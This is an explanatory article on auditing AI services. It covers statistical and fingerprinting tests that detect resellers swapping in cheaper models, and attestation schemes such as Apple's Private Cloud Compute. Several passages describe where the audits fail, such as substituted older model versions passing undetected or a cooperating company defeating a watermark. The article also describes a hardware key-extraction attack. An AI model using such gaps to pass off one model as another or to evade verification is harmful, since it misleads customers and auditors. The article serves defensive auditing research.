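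The German survey and the robo-adviser experiment can both be right, even though a certificate from TÜV itself made no difference to trust in the experiment. People can want independent testing in general and still learn little from one unfamiliar certificate, especially when the text beside it warns that the product may not work correctly.

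## Which model is answering and where the data goes

Users can rarely learn from an AI product's certificate which model wrote a particular answer or what happened to their question afterwards. The company has this information, but it doesn't appear on the screen. Researchers have developed statistical tests for checking which model is answering, and Apple has designed its phones to check the servers that handle some AI requests.

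Many apps and businesses pay for access to a model through a reseller, which passes their requests on and returns the text. Prices differ so much between models that the reseller has a reason to substitute a cheaper one. According to *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a million tokens (short pieces of text) written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 in March 2026, and a million from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano cost 40 cents. A reseller that charged for Opus but used Nano would cut its costs by about 98%. Swapping one answer in ten would save it almost 10%, and the other nine would still come from Opus.

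### Comparing two sets of answers

Asking a model its name doesn't help identify it, and a single answer proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor therefore collects many answers from both the suspect service and a trusted copy of the advertised model, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the gap roughly like this:

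gap = average similarity between two trusted answers + average similarity between two suspect answers − 2 × average similarity between a trusted and a suspect answer

Suppose the auditor repeatedly asks both models to name a fruit, and scores each pair of answers 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "apple" 70% of the time and "pear" 30%, while the suspect service answers "apple" 40% of the time and "pear" 60%. Two trusted answers match 58% of the time, two suspect answers 52%, and one of each 46%. The gap is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. It would be about zero if the models were identical, so the auditor calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. With about ten answers per question, this kind of test typically detected a changed model 77% of the time.

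Another approach, fingerprinting, is to send a service carefully chosen questions and look for the known model whose answers are most similar. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on six services they ran themselves, three honest and three with a substituted model. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. Comparing sets of answers missed 19% and raised false alarms 5% of the time.

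Those were favourable conditions. Honest companies also add their own instructions to a model, or change its temperature, a setting that controls how varied its answers are. Fang and colleagues tested five methods on services with different instructions and settings:

| Method | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers (Model Equality Testing) | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
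| Fingerprinting (LLMmap) | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Measuring how answers change when the question changes slightly (ZeroPrint) | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| Looking for biases in "random" choices (IRIS) | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| Asking about facts the model barely knows (KBF) | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

Model Equality Testing flagged every substitution, but it also flagged almost every service that ran the advertised model, so a flag was very weak evidence of substitution here. The false alarms arose partly because the method tests for any change in the answers, including harmless ones.

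Fang and colleagues designed the last method in the table. It uses questions that a model answers the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, while other models give different answers. These questions are moderately obscure, because most models know common facts, and a model guesses differently each time about very obscure ones. A repeated mistake is as useful as a correct answer, because the auditor only checks whether the suspect service agrees with the original model. In a larger trial with 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price range or a cheaper one, and passed all 16 honest services. The researchers were comparing their own method with rival methods they had adapted, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

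### When a reseller swaps only some answers

Partial substitution is harder to detect because most of the answers are real. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. They run their own copy of that model and calculate how surprising it finds each word of an answer. The score for the whole answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

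An honest company that uses a higher temperature makes all its answers somewhat more surprising. The researchers therefore find the temperature that best fits the whole batch, recalculate the scores, and count the answers that still have a z above 3. They flag the service if it has more of these answers than an honest company's settings would produce, which in their tests meant more than five to eight in 200.

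They tested this on two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using 200 requests per audit. Among 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Models from a different company were the easiest to detect, at 99% of the time or more.

The previous version of Qwen was much harder to detect. When one company supplied it, the test detected it 33% of the time in short answers and 69% in long ones. When it came from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected it in long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. A reseller could therefore keep selling the previous version as the current one with little risk of being detected by this test.

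An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a specialised chip. But the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model. The developers of Claude and the models behind ChatGPT don't release copies, so the method can't test services that claim to sell those models.

When Mei and colleagues adjusted Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings as their own method, it detected none of the 10% substitutions. The same test can therefore flag nearly every provider or none, depending on how much honest variation the auditor allows for.

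### What audits of real services found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. Some of these companies may have compressed the model to save computing power, a change customers might still want to know about.

Some unofficial resellers serve countries where the developers don't sell access. Zhang and colleagues examined three of them. Eleven of the 24 combinations of reseller and model failed the fingerprint check. For example, the model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4, a small free model.

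The number of real substitutions may be lower than 11. Fang and colleagues found that the same fingerprinting method flagged 5 of 16 honest services. At that rate, seven or eight of the 24 would fail even if none had substituted a model, compared with fewer than one at the 3% false-alarm rate from Zhang and colleagues' own trial. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was also a newer or larger model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 Mini, and a reseller wouldn't normally save money by making that swap.

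There is better evidence that customers got worse answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions when the researchers used it directly, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprint check still identified the right model at all three, so either the check missed a substitution or the resellers had changed something else that badly damaged the model's performance. A patient relying on an app built on one of these services would be just as badly off in both cases.

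Researchers use such resellers too. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, so some published results attributed to one model may have come from another.

Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten unnamed commercial resellers in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). Their software recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5's. Nine of the resellers offered GPT-5. The software recognised only 13%, 35% and 48% of the answers from three of them, and between 71% and 97% from the other six. One reseller also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices and usage figures implied, which a customer could have found with a calculator.

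Fang and colleagues audited 28 combinations of platform and model and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were offered as Claude models. On one platform, answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the original's recorded answers 48% of the time, while the original's own answers differed from each other only 4% of the time. Seven platforms sold Opus at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed the audit on five of them and the more expensive version on one, so an unusually low price is a warning sign that any customer can see.

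None of this shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google swaps models in its own products. When only the developer can run a model, auditors compare resellers with the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does the same, except for two families of openly available models, for which it uses copies run by the researchers. If a developer quietly replaced a model everywhere, the standard for comparison would change too. Auditors who had kept old answers might notice the change, but they couldn't tell a cheaper substitute from an ordinary unannounced update.

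### Why a chat user can't run these tests

Someone using a chat window has no trusted copy of the model to compare with, and would have to send hundreds of questions by hand. They usually can't control the temperature or switch off web search either.

The instructions that companies add to their chatbots are an even bigger obstacle. One honest service in Mei and colleagues' study added its own instructions to every request, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Almost every chatbot adds such instructions, so an alarm from a test run in a chat window would reflect the instructions more than the model. Users have to rely on an auditor and assume that the auditor's result is still true the next day.

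A company that wants to prove it is honest about which model it uses could help an auditor check. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a hidden mark in the reasoning summaries that many chatbots display. The auditor secretly chooses a set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the words to see whether a summary fits the model the company claims to use.

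With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the method detected between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The main experiment used four small models, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a leading chatbot. The company also has to cooperate, and the mark is less reliable if the company tries to defeat it. Even a genuine mark is evidence only about the summary, because a different model could have written the answer.

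Stronger proof has to come from the server itself. Some chips can prove to a remote user which software they are running, and a provider could use this to show which model it has loaded. Apple already uses the technique to support a privacy promise.

### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple introduced in 2024. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple, can access the personal data in those requests. Most companies could only ask users to believe this, but an iPhone checks part of it through attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a remote computer is running.

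1. Apple prepares a software image, which contains everything the server will run. It calculates a short code from the image, and changing any part of the image would change the code.
2. Apple adds the code to a public log. Anyone can read the log, and its design makes it hard to alter or remove an entry without outsiders noticing.
3. When a server starts, its hardware calculates the code for the software it has actually loaded. It signs the result with a secret key that belongs to that machine.
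4. Before sending anything, the phone checks the signature and looks for the code in the log.
5. If both are in order, the phone encrypts the request so that only a server that passed the check can read it. If the code isn't in the log, the phone doesn't send the data.

Apple also publishes the images so that outsiders can examine them. According to an Apple statement reproduced on the security site Vulners, researchers can compare each image with its entry in the log. Someone who finds that an image stores private messages could therefore show that it was allowed to run on Apple's servers.

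This also answers Willison's (2024) question of how such a system can prevent a later software change from breaking its privacy. Apple can still change the software, but it can't do so in secret, even briefly, because the new version will have a different code and phones won't use it until Apple has added that code to the log.

The phone does this checking, not the user, and Apple wrote the phone's software too. But researchers can buy iPhones and test whether they refuse a server that isn't in the log, whereas they can't enter a data centre to inspect the servers.

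### Who has to read the code

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If Apple published a software image that saved a copy of every request, and entered that image in the log, phones would accept it. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists the system's main requirements, which include using personal data only to answer the request, giving staff no special access to a running server, and preventing an attacker from singling out one user. A specialist has to study the software to find out whether it meets these requirements.

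Apple has made that work easier by releasing tools and a virtual research lab for examining the system, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. But *Apple Announcing Private Cloud Compute*, by Mithril Security, which sells a competing approach, fairly objects that Apple promised to publish only some of the source code, the version that programmers write and can read most easily. Researchers have to examine the rest in the form that machines run, which is slower and makes mistakes easier to miss.

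Researchers may also get the software late. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so an iPhone can send data to software that no outsider has yet been able to read. The log still discourages cheating because it commits Apple to one exact image that it will have to reveal, but this doesn't help a user whose data leaks before then.

A phone can confirm that a signature is valid, but users have to rely on auditors to check that Apple set up the signing hardware properly. In a public SOC 3 report for Apple (2025), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over the "provisioning system" for Private Cloud Compute from July 2024 to July 2025. Anyone can read this report, unlike the confidential SOC 2 reports of Delve's customers, but readers still depend on how carefully the auditor worked.

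### Apple's software in Google's buildings

At first, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new features would run on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model.

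Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) describes Apple's response to these concerns. Using Google's model doesn't by itself give Google the user's questions, since a model is a file that can run on a server Google can't see inside. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the system never stores the data, according to Stan. Apple says its privacy commitments extend to the new servers, so specialists can hold the software there to the same standard.

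The move does add companies that a user has to trust, since the proof now relies partly on Nvidia's hardware and Google's staff are the people near the machines. Attestation is reliable only if the keys inside the hardware stay secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from Intel and AMD systems and forge the proofs. The attack is a reason to care who has physical access to the servers, though it isn't evidence that anyone has broken into Private Cloud Compute.

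Meta and Google have built similar systems. Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The app checks the server's software against a log kept by an outside party, which makes it harder for Meta to tamper with the log. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system before its launch and found that small differences in timing could, in some circumstances, help to identify the person behind a request, a risk Google considered low. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the exposure of users' data, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it, which is the case many users worry about most. Public software images and an independent log make such a decision harder to hide.

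### A promise that users can't check

Most privacy promises about chatbots come without such proof. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

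Both statements may well be true. The similar findings don't disprove them, since two groups searching the same public DNA databases can find the same thing. But neither the Copenhagen researchers nor any other user can check either statement, because only Anthropic has the full training data and the records of which employees opened which conversations.

Asking Claude wouldn't settle whether the unpublished work was used in its training. A detailed description of the work would be suspicious, but failure to give one would prove little, because the text could have influenced Claude's training even if Claude can't repeat any of it.

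Attestation would help with only part of this. If Anthropic ran Claude on servers like Apple's, specialists could check whether the software kept conversations or let employees read them. Their findings could support the statement about the biology team, but only for future conversations. They couldn't show what Anthropic had done with conversations it already held, or prove that a training set assembled elsewhere left them out. That would require an outside auditor with access to the training data and internal records who was willing to publish an unfavourable result.

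A company may have good reasons to keep conversations, such as letting users return to them or investigating abuse, but users then have to trust its rules about who reads them. A scientist with an unpublished result can read those rules and look for an independent audit, but still has to decide whether to believe the company before pasting the result into the chat.
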